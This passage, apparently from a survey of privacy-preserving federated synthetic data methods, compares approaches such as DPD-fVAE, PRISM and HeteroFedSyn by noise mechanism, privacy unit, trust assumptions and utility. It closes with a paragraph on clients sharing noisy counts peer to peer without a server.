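| DPD-fVAE, central | Clipped decoder updates | User | Trusted server | Better than GS-WGAN for classifiers, worse than a well-tuned GAN |
| DPD-fVAE, local | Noisy decoder updates | Record, but the proof has a gap | No trusted server if the gap is fixed | Similar to a well-tuned GAN for classifiers |
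| Autoencoder for embeddings | Noisy decoder | Record | No trusted server | Similar or better |
| PRISM | Masks drawn from noisy probabilities | Record, but with no enforced sensitivity | No trusted server if the sensitivity is limited | Much better FID, with help from pretraining |
| Personalised diffusion | Noisy images | Record, with a very large ε | No trusted server | Not tested |
| HeteroFedSyn | Noisy counts | Record | No trusted server | Not tested directly |
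| Encrypted gene counts | Hidden values, split among three servers | Record, except for the exact averages | No two servers may collude | Not tested |
| Federated voting | Vote counts | Record or user | No trusted server with local noise; secure aggregation also needs honest clients | Not tested |

Count-based methods could also work without a server. Once a client has added enough noise to its counts, it can safely share them with anyone. Clients could pass the noisy counts from neighbour to neighbour until every client had the full set, and each could then choose the important pairs and build the artificial table itself. They would exchange counts only a few times, instead of averaging neural networks over thousands of rounds.
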